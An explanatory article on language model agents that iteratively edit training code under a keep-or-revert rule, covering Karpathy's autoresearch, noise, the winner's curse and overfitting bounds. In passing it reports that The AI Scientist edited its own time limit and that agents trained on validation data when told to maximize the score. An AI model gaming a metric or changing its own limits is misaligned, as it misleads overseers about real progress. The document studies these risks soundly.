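# Ratchet dynamics when language model agents iteratively edit their own training code

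## How a keep-or-revert loop works

A language model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands. Since 2024, researchers have used these agents to work on machine learning itself. In the simplest arrangement, an agent edits the program that trains a model, runs it and checks the score. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else. Some authors call this rule greedy acceptance. The resulting keep-or-revert loop can run for hundreds of rounds without human supervision.

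The agent rarely undoes an edit it has kept, so kept edits accumulate in one direction, like the turns of a ratchet. Researchers disagree about what accumulates. Every kept edit came with a better score, but a score can improve because the trained model got better, because of a lucky measurement, or because the edit exploits a weakness in the scoring. Another worry is that early choices commit the loop to a path where it soon stops finding improvements. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the loop works, and the best-known example is small enough to describe almost completely.

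### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch* in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). *Autoresearch*, which has three main files, gives an agent a small language model to train on a single graphics processor and leaves it to experiment overnight.

The first, `prepare.py`, contains what must stay the same between experiments: the data, the evaluation code, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short chunks (tokens) that a language model reads and predicts. The agent may not edit this file. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a third-party description of the code, lists the file's constants, including a training limit of 300 seconds, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about 21 million tokens of evaluation text from one fixed file. If the agent could change these constants, it could improve its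 score by altering the test.

The second file, `train.py`, holds the model, the optimizer and the training procedure in about 630 lines. The agent edits only this file and can change anything in it, including the number of layers, the learning rates, the attention pattern and the optimizer itself. One edit from an early run halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that it made more updates in the time available. This was one of 15 edits the agent kept from 83 experiments, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List.

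The human writes the third file, `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions in plain English. A fork (an adapted copy) for Apple computers, also titled *autoresearch*, keeps much of Karpathy's wording. The agent must first run the script unchanged to get a baseline. After that, it must not pause to ask whether to continue, since the human may be asleep. If it gets stuck, it may rewind to an earlier version, but only "very very sparingly (if ever)".

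In each round, the agent edits `train.py` and commits the change to git, which records each version of the code. It then trains the model for five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up, and records the result in a log. If the score improves, the agent keeps the commit and builds the next edit on it. If the score gets worse, it resets git to the previous commit. When a run crashes, the agent fixes trivial bugs and abandons ideas that look fundamentally broken. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

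Karpathy fixes the training time rather than the number of training steps, so he can compare a large, slow model with a small, fast one. He acknowledges that this makes results from different machines incomparable, because the loop searches for whatever learns best in five minutes on the hardware it runs on.

The agent reads the score, decides whether to keep the change and runs the git command itself, with no separate program enforcing the rule. Karpathy also suggests starting the agent with "all permissions" disabled, which in practice means removing the prompts at which a human would approve each command, so the lock on `prepare.py` depends largely on the agent following instructions. In the Apple version of *autoresearch*, the agent is instructed to weigh complexity as well as the score, so a tiny gain from twenty lines of ugly code is probably not worth keeping, while an equal score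 from simpler code is.

### The score

The score is val_bpb, validation bits per byte. It measures how well the trained model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. For each token in the evaluation text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Then

```
val_bpb = sum of (-ln p) over all tokens / (ln 2 × number of bytes in those tokens)
```

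The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Special tokens that represent no text, such as the start-of-document marker, do not count.

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", which is 11 bytes long, and the tokenizer splits it into "the", " cat" and " sat". If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, their losses are 3, 4 and 4 bits. The total is 11 bits over 11 bytes, so val_bpb is 1.00. If an edit to the training code produces a model that gives " sat" a probability of 1/8, the total falls to 10 bits and the score to 0.91. Dividing by bytes keeps the score from depending on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a tokenizer treated "the cat" as one token and the model gave it a probability of 1/128, the original total would still be 11 bits and the score 1.00, but the average loss per token would rise from 3.7 bits to 5.5.

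Real differences are much smaller than in this example. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured about 0.991 for Karpathy's starting script and roughly 0.977 for the better search methods they tried after 24 hours. A full day of search improved the result by only about 0.014, so the decision to keep a single edit often depends on the third decimal place.

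### The rule and its vocabulary

Without the exceptions for simplicity and for repairable crashes, the procedure is short:

```
incumbent  = the original train.py
best_score = score(incumbent)

repeat until a human stops the run:
    candidate = incumbent plus one edit by the agent
    s = score(candidate)        # train 5 minutes, measure val_bpb
    if the run finished and s < best_score:
        incumbent  = candidate  # keep
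        best_score = s
    else:
        discard candidate       # revert to the incumbent
```

The *incumbent* is the best-scoring version so far. The *selection set* is the data `score` uses to measure candidates. A *held-out set* is data that plays no part in any decision to keep or revert, and autoresearch as published has none. The two lines under the `if` show the *ratchet*, since `best_score` can only fall and the incumbent changes only when it does. These lines never measure the incumbent again, so later candidates have to beat the score from the run that made it the incumbent.

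An outsider needs a held-out set to check the result. *Inflation* is how much better one version scores on the selection set than on held-out data. *Overstatement* is how much larger the gain over a whole run is on the selection set than on held-out data. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the baseline scores 0.991 on the selection set and 0.993 on held-out data, and the final version scores 0.976 and 0.982. The final version's inflation is 0.006. The gain is 0.015 on the selection set and 0.011 on held-out data, so the overstatement is 0.004. Most of the apparent gain is real, even though both versions score better on the selection set than on held-out data.

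Held-out data can reveal an edit that fits only the selection set. It will not reveal every *gaming edit*, an edit that raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, because some gaming edits raise the score on any data.

The literature uses terms loosely here. *RoboPhD* (2026), which adapts autoresearch to other kinds of task, says its keep-or-discard decisions are based on a "held-out validation set". Data used to make such decisions is a selection set, even if it is carefully kept apart from the training data.

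The keep-or-revert rule is not specific to language models. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation, adds a held-out split, and notes that the pattern suits any task with a fast metric that a script can compute. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) keeps the commit-and-revert prompt nearly unchanged but lets the experimenters control what the agent can see of the validation data.

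### Chains and trees

Keeping the best version is one of several ways to organise such a search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them using a tree in which each node is a version of the code and branches lead to the versions built on it.

| Search strategy | The next edit starts from | A version that scores worse | The run returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | the latest version | stays in the chain | the last version |
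| Keep-or-revert (autoresearch) | the incumbent | disappears from the code | the best-scoring version |
| Tree search (AIDE) | nothing (a new draft), a broken version, or the best-scoring version | stays in the tree | the best-scoring version |

Suppose lower scores are better and the baseline scores 0.990. A first edit lowers the score to 0.985, and a second raises it to 0.988. The single chain builds its third edit on the 0.988 version, while the keep-or-revert loop builds on the 0.985 version. The single chain therefore keeps its mistakes, but it can also benefit from a change that hurts at first and helps only when combined with a later one. The keep-or-revert loop reverts such a change before the later one is tried.

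AIDE, from the company Weco AI, is the most widely used of the tree searches. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIDE* how the language model has three jobs: drafting a program from scratch, debugging one that failed, and improving one that works by a single "atomic" change whose effect is easy to measure. Ordinary, fixed code chooses the job and the version to work on, whereas in autoresearch the agent makes these choices itself. In the configuration that *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) examines, AIDE writes five separate drafts, then picks at random between debugging a broken version and improving the best-scoring working one.

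So AIDE's tree search is greedier than the name suggests. AIDE starts from several drafts and keeps its failed attempts, which gives it some protection against a poor first idea. But once the drafts exist, it spends most of its improvement effort on the best version so far, and at the end it returns the version with the highest measured score. Any bias from picking the top score therefore affects AIDE as well.

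### Older relatives

Computer scientists have long called this kind of rule hill climbing, because it means trying a step from the current position and taking it only if it leads upward. The method takes little computation, but it is known to sometimes stop on a small hill when there is a higher one nearby. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) ran about a hundred experiments in sequence against a "champion" version of an image classifier. They describe their commit-or-discard rule as isomorphic to greedy hill climbing.

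Automated machine learning, or AutoML, had already applied this general kind of search to training. Its programs tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or search over network designs, but only within a set of options that a human defines beforehand. Jiang and colleagues present search over code as the way to remove that restriction. They also mention that hyperparameter search risks overfitting to the validation set, so the concern that a search's scores may overstate the real improvement predates language model agents.

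*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used language models for the whole research process. The system started from a template, such as code that trains a small transformer on Shakespeare, then proposed ideas and checked them against the literature. For each idea, a coding assistant edited the template and ran up to five rounds of experiments. In some runs it also edited its own time limit. The system then wrote a paper and reviewed it, for less than $15 a paper. The experiments for each idea ran in sequence, and an archive of ideas and reviews carried over to the next idea, so this was not a keep-or-revert loop.

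The later version comes closer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that needs no template and runs a tree search in four stages: a first working prototype, hyperparameter tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising version to build on in the next, so the ratchet advances once per stage and depends on a model's judgement rather than a single number. The system also repeats experiments with different random seeds to measure how much results vary, which autoresearch does not do. One of three manuscripts the team submitted to a conference workshop scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and the team withdrew the paper as planned.

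### Did autoresearch rediscover AutoML?

Within days, critics complained that Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of what Google, Microsoft and others had used for years (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because in autoresearch a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up online.

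Ferreira and colleagues compared classical hyperparameter search with agents that edit code. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script and gave nine methods the same 24 hours of processor time, with three repetitions each. The best purely classical method was TPE, which estimates from past trials which settings tend to score well and samples more like them. It reached an average score of 0.9768, where lower is better. An agent free to edit the code reached 0.9814 with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model. When the Qwen agent could change only the 14 hyperparameters, it reached 0.9904, which was worse than random search at 0.9873.

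Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fall short of the best classical methods. That seems right for the Qwen agent. But Opus trailed TPE by only 0.0002, and results varied by about ten times that much between repetitions, so it is fairer to call that a tie. Karpathy has a point about the search space, since the agent was competitive only because it was free to write code. But the comparison contradicts his "totally useless", at least for hyperparameter search, the part of AutoML that these experiments cover. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus revised some of a classical optimizer's proposals. The critics are also right that the accept-or-reject rule is old, so the loop has the rule's known weaknesses.

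### Whose training code?

In almost all studies, an agent's "own training code" is its own only in the sense that the agent is in charge of it. The agent is a large commercial or open model, and the code it edits trains a different, much smaller one. Kahn makes this point about autoresearch, in which the trained model has about 50 million parameters. Qwen3.5-27B, the agent in most of the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, has 27 billion, about 500 times as many.

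The loop therefore keeps nothing that makes the agent better at research. The agent's weights are the same in the hundredth round as in the first, and only a script and a log accumulate. Few experiments have an agent edit the training of a model like itself. Karpathy expects that to change, and told his followers that "all LLM frontier labs will do this". Kahn says those labs' training code is orders of magnitude longer than 630 lines.

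## The case that the changes a loop keeps are real progress

Karpathy thinks the gains from these loops are real. His plan for larger models, as Kahn quotes it, is to let a swarm of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". That works only if an edit that helps a small model tends to help a bigger one, and there is no reason to expect that of an edit that scored well only by luck.

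One overnight autoresearch session of 126 experiments lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697. According to VentureBeat, one user asked whether anyone would notice a difference of that size, and Karpathy answered that these were "real and substantial gains". Another user asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, since the agent tests every change on the same text.

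Karpathy's best evidence comes from a longer run, whose gains carried over to a model twice as deep. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a later paper by Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu of Amazon, proposes a general reason why such gains might usually be real.

### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy maintains nanochat, an open project for training a small chat model cheaply. Its contributors compete to reduce "time to GPT-2", the time that a machine with eight H100 graphics processors needs to train a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scores 0.2565, and its original training took 168 hours. By early March 2026, nanochat needed 2.02 hours to beat that score.

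Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the model. When he applied them to the record-holding 24-layer model, its time fell 11 percent to 1.80 hours. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* confirms both times and both depths, and credits all the improvements in the new record to a private version of autoresearch. The counts of 700 and 20 come from Karpathy's post about the run, which Kahn and VentureBeat report.

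The record is hard to explain as luck in the final measurement. Karpathy had trained the previous version seven times with identical settings, and because training is slightly random, its CORE score ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. He trained the new version five times and got an average of 0.2690, higher than the best of the seven earlier runs. CORE is also a fairly independent check, since the agent chose its changes by how well the model predicted text.

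The two versions have almost the same val_bpb, 0.71808 for the new one and 0.71854 for the old, because Karpathy used the improvement to shorten training. He trained the new version on 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of the 9.5 the old one needed, which accounts for most of the 11 percent saving in time. Judging by the CORE scores, he could have cut training further, but val_bpb is less noisy, and on that measure the new version was only slightly better.

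The test at 24 layers could have failed. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that nanochat's batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) was right for 12 layers but too small for 26, and he had to write a rule to adjust it for depth. Some of the agent's changes also make sense apart from their scores. VentureBeat reports that the agent caught oversights in attention scaling and regularization that Karpathy had missed. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, one of the gains in the overnight session came from regularizing the value embeddings, a group of weights that previously had no regularization.

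The result is weaker evidence about single edits, because the leaderboard shows only the combined effect of the 20 improvements, although VentureBeat writes that they "transferred perfectly". If fifteen helped and five did nothing, the record could look the same. In another session, the agent kept a change that only replaced the random seed. A reader on Hacker News asked whether such gains were useful ideas or "industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset and hardware. The 24-layer test changes the size of the model but not the training data or the type of processor.

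Another reader there worried about the short runs, because an edit might speed up the first five minutes of training but lower the quality a model can eventually reach. The results are somewhat reassuring on this point. Each of the agent's 700 experiments took about four minutes, if they ran one after another, and the combined changes still helped in a run of nearly two hours.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, counts the nanochat speed-ups among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions" (METR, 2026). It sees more value in public challenges where progress accumulates, because they let it compare agents with people over time. nanochat's leaderboard allows a small comparison of this kind. The last row comes from Karpathy's comments on Hacker News.

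| 2026 | Main change | Source of the change | Hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 24-layer baseline | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
| February 2 | lower-precision arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| February 5 | larger batch size | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| March 3 | different training data | a contributor and Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| March 9 | about 20 changes | agent, first round | 1.80 | 11% |
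| March | tuning and new architecture code | agent, second round | 1.65 | 8% |

The agent's first round of changes saved more training time than either of Karpathy's February records, but much less than the switch to new training data. The agent could not have made that switch in the published version of autoresearch, because the file it may not edit determines the training data.

For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project for training small language models quickly. The agent returned a lot of tuning and some new components, a few of which helped. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a related speed contest and released about 10,000 run logs, reports a similar pattern. Its agents were very good at tuning and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving.

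A borrowed idea can cut training time as much as an original one, so borrowing doesn't make the gains less real. It may even help explain them. If agents mostly assemble methods the field already knows, the result should be easy to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu's theory starts from this idea.

### Why a short recipe cannot overfit much

One reply to the "industrialized overfitting" question was that machine learning researchers basically do that already. They have scored many ideas on the same public benchmarks for years, and most of their progress is not an accident of particular test items. Bertran, Roth and Wu cite Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 collected new test images for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements made on the old ones largely carried over. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and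 final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu think the reason is that successful methods are short to describe. The method that survives hundreds of experiments is often a familiar type of network with a familiar optimizer and a few settings. A knowledgeable colleague could rebuild it from one line of notes, which is too short to record much about the quirks of a particular test set.

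The mathematics starts from a single model that somebody chose without looking at the selection set. Its error rate there will probably be close to its true error rate, the one it would have on endless fresh data from the same source. With a thousand such models, a few will probably look much better than they are, so a guarantee that covers all of them needs a wider margin. The width depends on how many models were possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

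```
|selection error - true error|  <=  sqrt( ln(2M / δ) / (2n) )
```

where

- n is the number of items in the selection set;
- M is the number of descriptions that could have come out of the search, each leading to one model. The list must exist before anyone looks at the selection set;
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05.

The error on each item must lie between 0 and 1, as it does when an answer is simply right or wrong.

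With 5,000 items and δ at 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for a single model and 4.2 points for a million possible models. It grows this slowly because M, the number of possible models, enters the formula only through its logarithm. In base 2, that logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one description from the list. The margin therefore depends on the length of the description, however many experiments led to it.

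The person who turns the description back into a model can know any amount about machine learning, but must know nothing about the selection set. For instance, a description can specify an entire optimization algorithm with the name "Muon", which takes only a token or two, because a competent reader will know what it refers to.

The bound is loose for prompts, though. If a description can be any string of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin on 5,000 items is about 19 points, too wide to certify anything of interest. The formula counts every possible string, and nearly all are gibberish no agent would write. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge this and treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of description length. A tighter bound would weight each prompt by its probability under a language model, but they leave open how to build a suitable one.

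### Letting the agent see one bit at a time

They get a much better guarantee by restricting what the agent sees during the search. In their version of the *ladder*, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards, the agent submits a model and learns only whether it beat the best so far. The incumbent changes exactly as it does in autoresearch, but an autoresearch agent also sees the score.

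The agent then learns only a string of yeses and noes about the selection set. With the agent's random choices held fixed, each possible string leads to one final model, which could be found by feeding the agent that string as made-up answers, without opening the selection set. Doing this for every possible string would list every model the run could produce. The real run must end at one of them, so the bound applies, with M as the number of strings.

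That number is smaller than it might seem. The first submission always gets a yes, because there is nothing to beat. For the model at the j-th improvement, all that matters is where the other j − 1 yeses fell among the remaining submissions. If the agent may submit T models in total, this gives

```
N_j      = (T - 1) choose (j - 1)
margin_j = sqrt( ln(2 N_j / δ_j) / (2n) )
```

With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements, splitting a total risk of 0.05 evenly over the improvements makes each δ_j about 0.007, so 2/δ_j is 280.

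- At the first improvement N is 1. The logarithm of 280 is 5.63, and dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.024, or 2.4 points.
- At the seventh, N is 49 choose 6, about 14 million. The logarithm rises to 22.1 and the margin to 0.047, or 4.7 points.

Allowing for 14 million possible histories therefore only about doubles the margin. All seven margins hold at once with 95 percent confidence, so if the intervals around an early and a late version do not overlap, the progress between them is real. When the score is a plain accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the intervals. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at 94 percent, the last interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

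The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of submissions and improvements before the run, and autoresearch as published has no such limits. Longer runs also need more data. With 700 submissions and 20 improvements, roughly the size of Karpathy's run, the formula gives a margin of 9.6 points on the same 5,000 items, and halving that margin would take 20,000 items. The bound also does not apply to val_bpb, which can exceed 1.

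Bertran, Roth and Wu tested an agent that received only yes-or-no feedback, running it three times on each of eight tasks. On held-out data, it did as well as an agent that saw full scores, or slightly better. They infer that much of the useful signal is coarse, because the agent mostly chooses between methods that differ enough for a yes or no to tell them apart.

### Rebuilding a method from 32 tokens

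Their other experiment directly tests whether successful methods are short to describe. An agent built on Claude Opus ran a loop much like autoresearch for up to several hundred rounds per task, and saw only each model's score. After each improvement, a second agent read the logs and described the method twice, once in at most 64 tokens and once in at most 32. A third agent, with no memory of the search, received a description and the training data. It wrote its own training script in a separate workspace, without the original code or the selection set, and was told not to tune anything. The rebuilt model counted as a match if its score on the selection set was at most 5 percent worse, in relative terms, than the original's.

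| Task | Selection set | Rebuilt from 32 tokens | Ladder margin at the last improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 points |
| Synthetic gene expression | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 2.1 points |
| Sentiment of short texts | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 2.5 points |
| ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 2.0 points |
| Image generation by diffusion | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | does not apply |
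| Reward model for chat answers | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | does not apply |
| Language model on WikiText-103 | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | does not apply |

In total, the fresh agents matched 38 of 41 versions, and the longer notes gave the same count. The agents needed the notes to do this. When Bertran, Roth and Wu gave them a blank note on six of the tasks, the agents got about as far as the first version of the original search and never came near the later ones.

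In the language model task, the closest to autoresearch, the search ended with a 12-layer model and about 30 non-default choices. The 64-token note is barely readable shorthand that begins "12L 768 6h128 rope", meaning 12 layers, a width of 768, six attention heads of size 128 and a standard way of encoding word positions. Bertran, Roth and Wu shortened the note step by step and gave each version to five fresh agents. Held-out performance stayed level down to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, because the note no longer had room for the batch size, the relative width of the feed-forward layers and a normalization step inside attention.

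Sixteen tokens are too few to list thirty choices, so either most of the thirty added little, or the fresh agents made the same choices again from general knowledge. In both cases, the agents needed only a handful of decisions from the search. That supports the view that the gain is real, but it also suggests that many of the changes a ratchet accumulates have little effect.

A theory like this should also fail when the gains are false, so Bertran, Roth and Wu tried to produce false gains. They told the agents that their only objective was to maximize the validation score, and gave them the validation examples and labels. For some tasks they also shrank the selection set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The agents soon found that training on the validation data was the best strategy. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the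 held-out score.

They then gave fresh agents 128-token notes on all 102 versions. In all 38 overfitted cases, the rebuilt model's validation score fell more than 5 percent short of the original's, so the test caught every one. It also wrongly flagged 6 of the 64 versions that were not overfitted, a specificity of 91 percent. The test is a useful check for gross cheating, but it was bound to do well against this kind, because an agent without the validation data cannot train on it, however good its instructions are.

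### How far the argument reaches

The prompt-length bound applies only to the rebuilt model. It gives no guarantee for the original, which came from a search in which the agent saw hundreds of scores. When a fresh agent matches the original from a short note, that is good evidence that the original was sound too, but Bertran, Roth and Wu are clear that it is not a certificate. Someone who wants the guarantee could use the rebuilt model. The ladder does cover the original, but it requires hiding the scores from the agent.

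Both guarantees assume that the agent has no other source of information about the selection set, but a language model might have seen a public benchmark during training. Bertran, Roth and Wu point out that their agents improved gradually, whereas an agent working from memory might have started near its best. They also note that the fresh agents did worse when the notes became very short. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive and suggest testing on data newer than the model.

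In the honest runs, a neutral prompt told the agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric, and the software around the agents kept the validation examples out of their workspace. Autoresearch as published has no such barrier, because the evaluation text sits on the machine where the agent works. In the overfitted runs, the same agents exploited validation data when they could reach it and were told to win. Bertran, Roth and Wu changed both conditions at once, so it is unclear which matters more.

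A short description also doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. An edit that exploits a flaw in the scoring code may take ten tokens to describe, and a fresh agent could rebuild it perfectly from that description.

My main doubt would be about size, if this were a bet on Karpathy's kind of loop.

The searches in these experiments found between four and eight improvements per task, often large ones, while Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, many of them small. The 5 percent tolerance is wider than the entire gain from the overnight session, which lowered val_bpb by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. If all of that gain had been luck, a fresh agent could have built a model no better than the starting script's and still counted as a match.

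Bertran, Roth and Wu have finer evidence. In the ladder runs on the five classification tasks, accuracy on the selection set and on held-out data differed by at most 1.9 points, and the language model recipe kept its held-out performance at 16 tokens. These results establish that a search that gains ten points has mostly found real improvements, but they don't show that a single edit is real progress when autoresearch keeps it because val_bpb improved in the third decimal place.

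## The case that a loop keeps luck and reports it as progress

Karpathy published autoresearch with a staircase chart of one run, in which each step marks a change the agent kept. A reader in simonpure's Hacker News thread asked about the last step, labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, including the model's starting weights. Changing the seed changes those choices but not the method. The agent kept the new seed because the score improved.

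In the next overnight session, seed 137 did not help, and neither did a short warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low value. Karpathy noted both failures and called such findings fragile.

When a new random seed improves a score, the gain is easy to recognise as luck because there is no reason to expect one seed to beat another. Luck is harder to recognise in most other edits because they come with a plausible reason. If an agent raises a learning rate by a tenth and gets the same improvement, its log looks like a record of research. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, argue that a loop will usually overstate its own progress because it uses the same noisy score to decide what to keep and to measure the gain. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. A change selected for its high measured score probably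 had some luck in that measurement.

### A loop with nothing to find

Suppose someone scores a training script once, then reruns it 100 times unchanged, treating each rerun as a new edit. The loop keeps a run if it beats the best score so far. Because the code is identical, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the kth run, counting the first, has a 1 in k chance of being the best so far. The expected number of kept "improvements" is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101, or about 4.2.

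If the scores are normally distributed, the best one is about 2.5 standard deviations above the script's true level. The first score equals the true level on average, so the log shows an average gain of the same size.

| Re-runs of unchanged code | Kept "improvements" | Best score beats the true level by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 standard deviations |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

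When a hundred runs differ only by luck, about half of the new best scores come in the first ten runs, and the rest are spread over the next ninety. A chart of the best score therefore rises steeply and then levels off. Real research produces the same shape as the easy ideas run out, so a rising chart alone does not prove that the agent improved its training code.

The developer Dean Sharon complains in *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch* that autoresearch doesn't estimate its noise. After 700 experiments, Sharon had six improvements, the number that pure noise would produce, and "zero confidence in any of them".

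Karpathy's early run did better. It kept 15 of 83 changes. With noise alone, it would have kept about four, and would have kept 15 less than once in ten thousand runs, so the agent almost certainly found at least one real improvement.

Most of the 15 could still have been luck. When a large real improvement arrives, its score becomes the new one to beat. That score comes from a single run with ordinary luck, whereas many earlier attempts had pushed up the old one, so later edits can again beat it by luck more easily. Suppose four large improvements are evenly spaced among 79 edits that do nothing. Each of the five stretches of idle edits would add about 2.4 lucky ones, so the loop would keep about 16 changes, about 12 of them because of luck.

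### How much does a training run vary?

The size of a gain is more informative than the number of steps, but only if we know how much val_bpb varies when nothing except the seed changes. Autoresearch doesn't measure that variation.

The closest measurement is in *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026), which studies how to pay contributors to open contests that work like autoresearch. They ran the Apple version on a Mac mini and compared the original script with a copy in which they had only renamed the variable `t_start` to `t_begin`. In 20 comparisons, each using one new run of each script, the renamed copy won 8 times, by about 0.011 on average. The standard deviation of the unchanged script was between 0.011 and 0.0185, depending on the session and on whether they also varied the order of the data.

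A Mac mini completes only about 20 optimizer steps in five minutes, so the model has barely begun to learn, and Karpathy's H100 probably gives steadier scores. The comparison also makes lucky wins more likely than autoresearch does, because the original script was rerun each time. Only one of the twenty renamed copies beat the best of five earlier runs of the original. Some edits on the same machine had effects far larger than the noise. Halving the model's depth setting, for example, improved the score by about 0.37.

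Zanolini and Le also cite a study by Mengye Ren, who ran one unchanged program 693 times on a benchmark modelled on a speed contest for training language models. Ren estimates that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements, even if it required a saving of at least 64 optimizer steps.

Longer training does not remove the problem. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters for nearly three and a half hours per run on eight A100 processors. Its loss on a fixed test set was 3.692 nats per token with seed 42 and 3.654 with seed 67. That difference of 0.038 is larger than the gains from gradient clipping (0.014) or adding bias terms to the attention layers (0.023), two of the interventions the project was meant to test. The standard deviation over three seeds, a very small sample, was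 about 0.015 nats per token, or about 0.005 bits per byte if a token averages 4.5 bytes.

Fixing the seed can hide this variation. When Thomas retrained the seed-42 model on another machine more than a month later, the weights matched bit for bit, so the re-run showed no noise. But an edit that adds weights or creates them in a different order also changes which random numbers the weights receive. The difference between the edited model's score and the incumbent's then reflects luck as well as the change in method.

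None of these measurements comes from Karpathy's setup, so the spreads in this table are assumptions. The table compares them with the 0.0282 drop in val_bpb over the overnight session of 126 experiments.

| Assumed standard deviation | Basis | Gain from luck alone in 126 re-runs | Share of the overnight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | a guess for a well-trained small model | 0.003 | 9% |
| 0.005 | Thomas's three seeds, converted | 0.013 | 46% |
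| 0.011 | low end of the Mac mini runs | 0.028 | 101% |

The last row probably overstates how much runs vary on an H100. Repeated day-long searches by Ferreira and colleagues ended within roughly 0.002 of each other, which would be surprising if single runs varied by 0.011. If single runs vary by about 0.001 instead, luck explains little of the overnight gain. It could still explain many of the individual steps, because the difference between two runs would vary by 0.0014, and many kept edits gain about that much or less.

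An edit can also change the noise. On the Mac mini, Zanolini and Le found that halving both the batch size and the depth setting raised the standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.112. A keep-or-revert loop is more likely to keep edits that add noise. If the bar is 2.5 standard deviations above the true level, an edit that does nothing has a 0.6 percent chance of beating it, but an edit that only doubles the standard deviation has an 11 percent chance. A loop could therefore collect changes that make training less reliable and log them as improvements.

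### Hu and Tang's model of a single decision

Hu and Tang describe a loop that proposes K changes per round, scores each against the incumbent on the same items, and keeps the best one if its measured gain is positive. They split each measured gain into three parts:

```
measured gain of candidate k = d_k + c + u_k

d_k = true gain, with mean m and standard deviation s
c   = error shared by all candidates in the round
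u_k = error of candidate k alone, with standard deviation e_u
```

The candidates share an error because they are all compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent scored below its true level, every candidate looks better by comparison than it is. This shared error affects whether the loop accepts any candidate, but not which one ranks first. The candidates' individual errors affect the ranking, so the winner is often the one with the luckiest error.

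The expected overstatement of the top candidate is

```
overstatement = (1 - h) × w × κ_K  +  average of c

w   = sqrt(s² + e_u²)    spread of the measured gains within a round
h   = s² / w²            share of that spread (as variance) that is real
κ_K = expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution
```

κ is 1.03 for four candidates, and c averages zero on a fresh selection set. If the true spread is 3 accuracy points and the individual error is 4, then w is 5 and h is 0.36. The top candidate's measured lead over the average candidate is 5 × 1.03, about 5.2 points, of which 1.9 are real and 3.3 are luck. If the candidates were all equally good, h would be zero and the whole lead would be luck.

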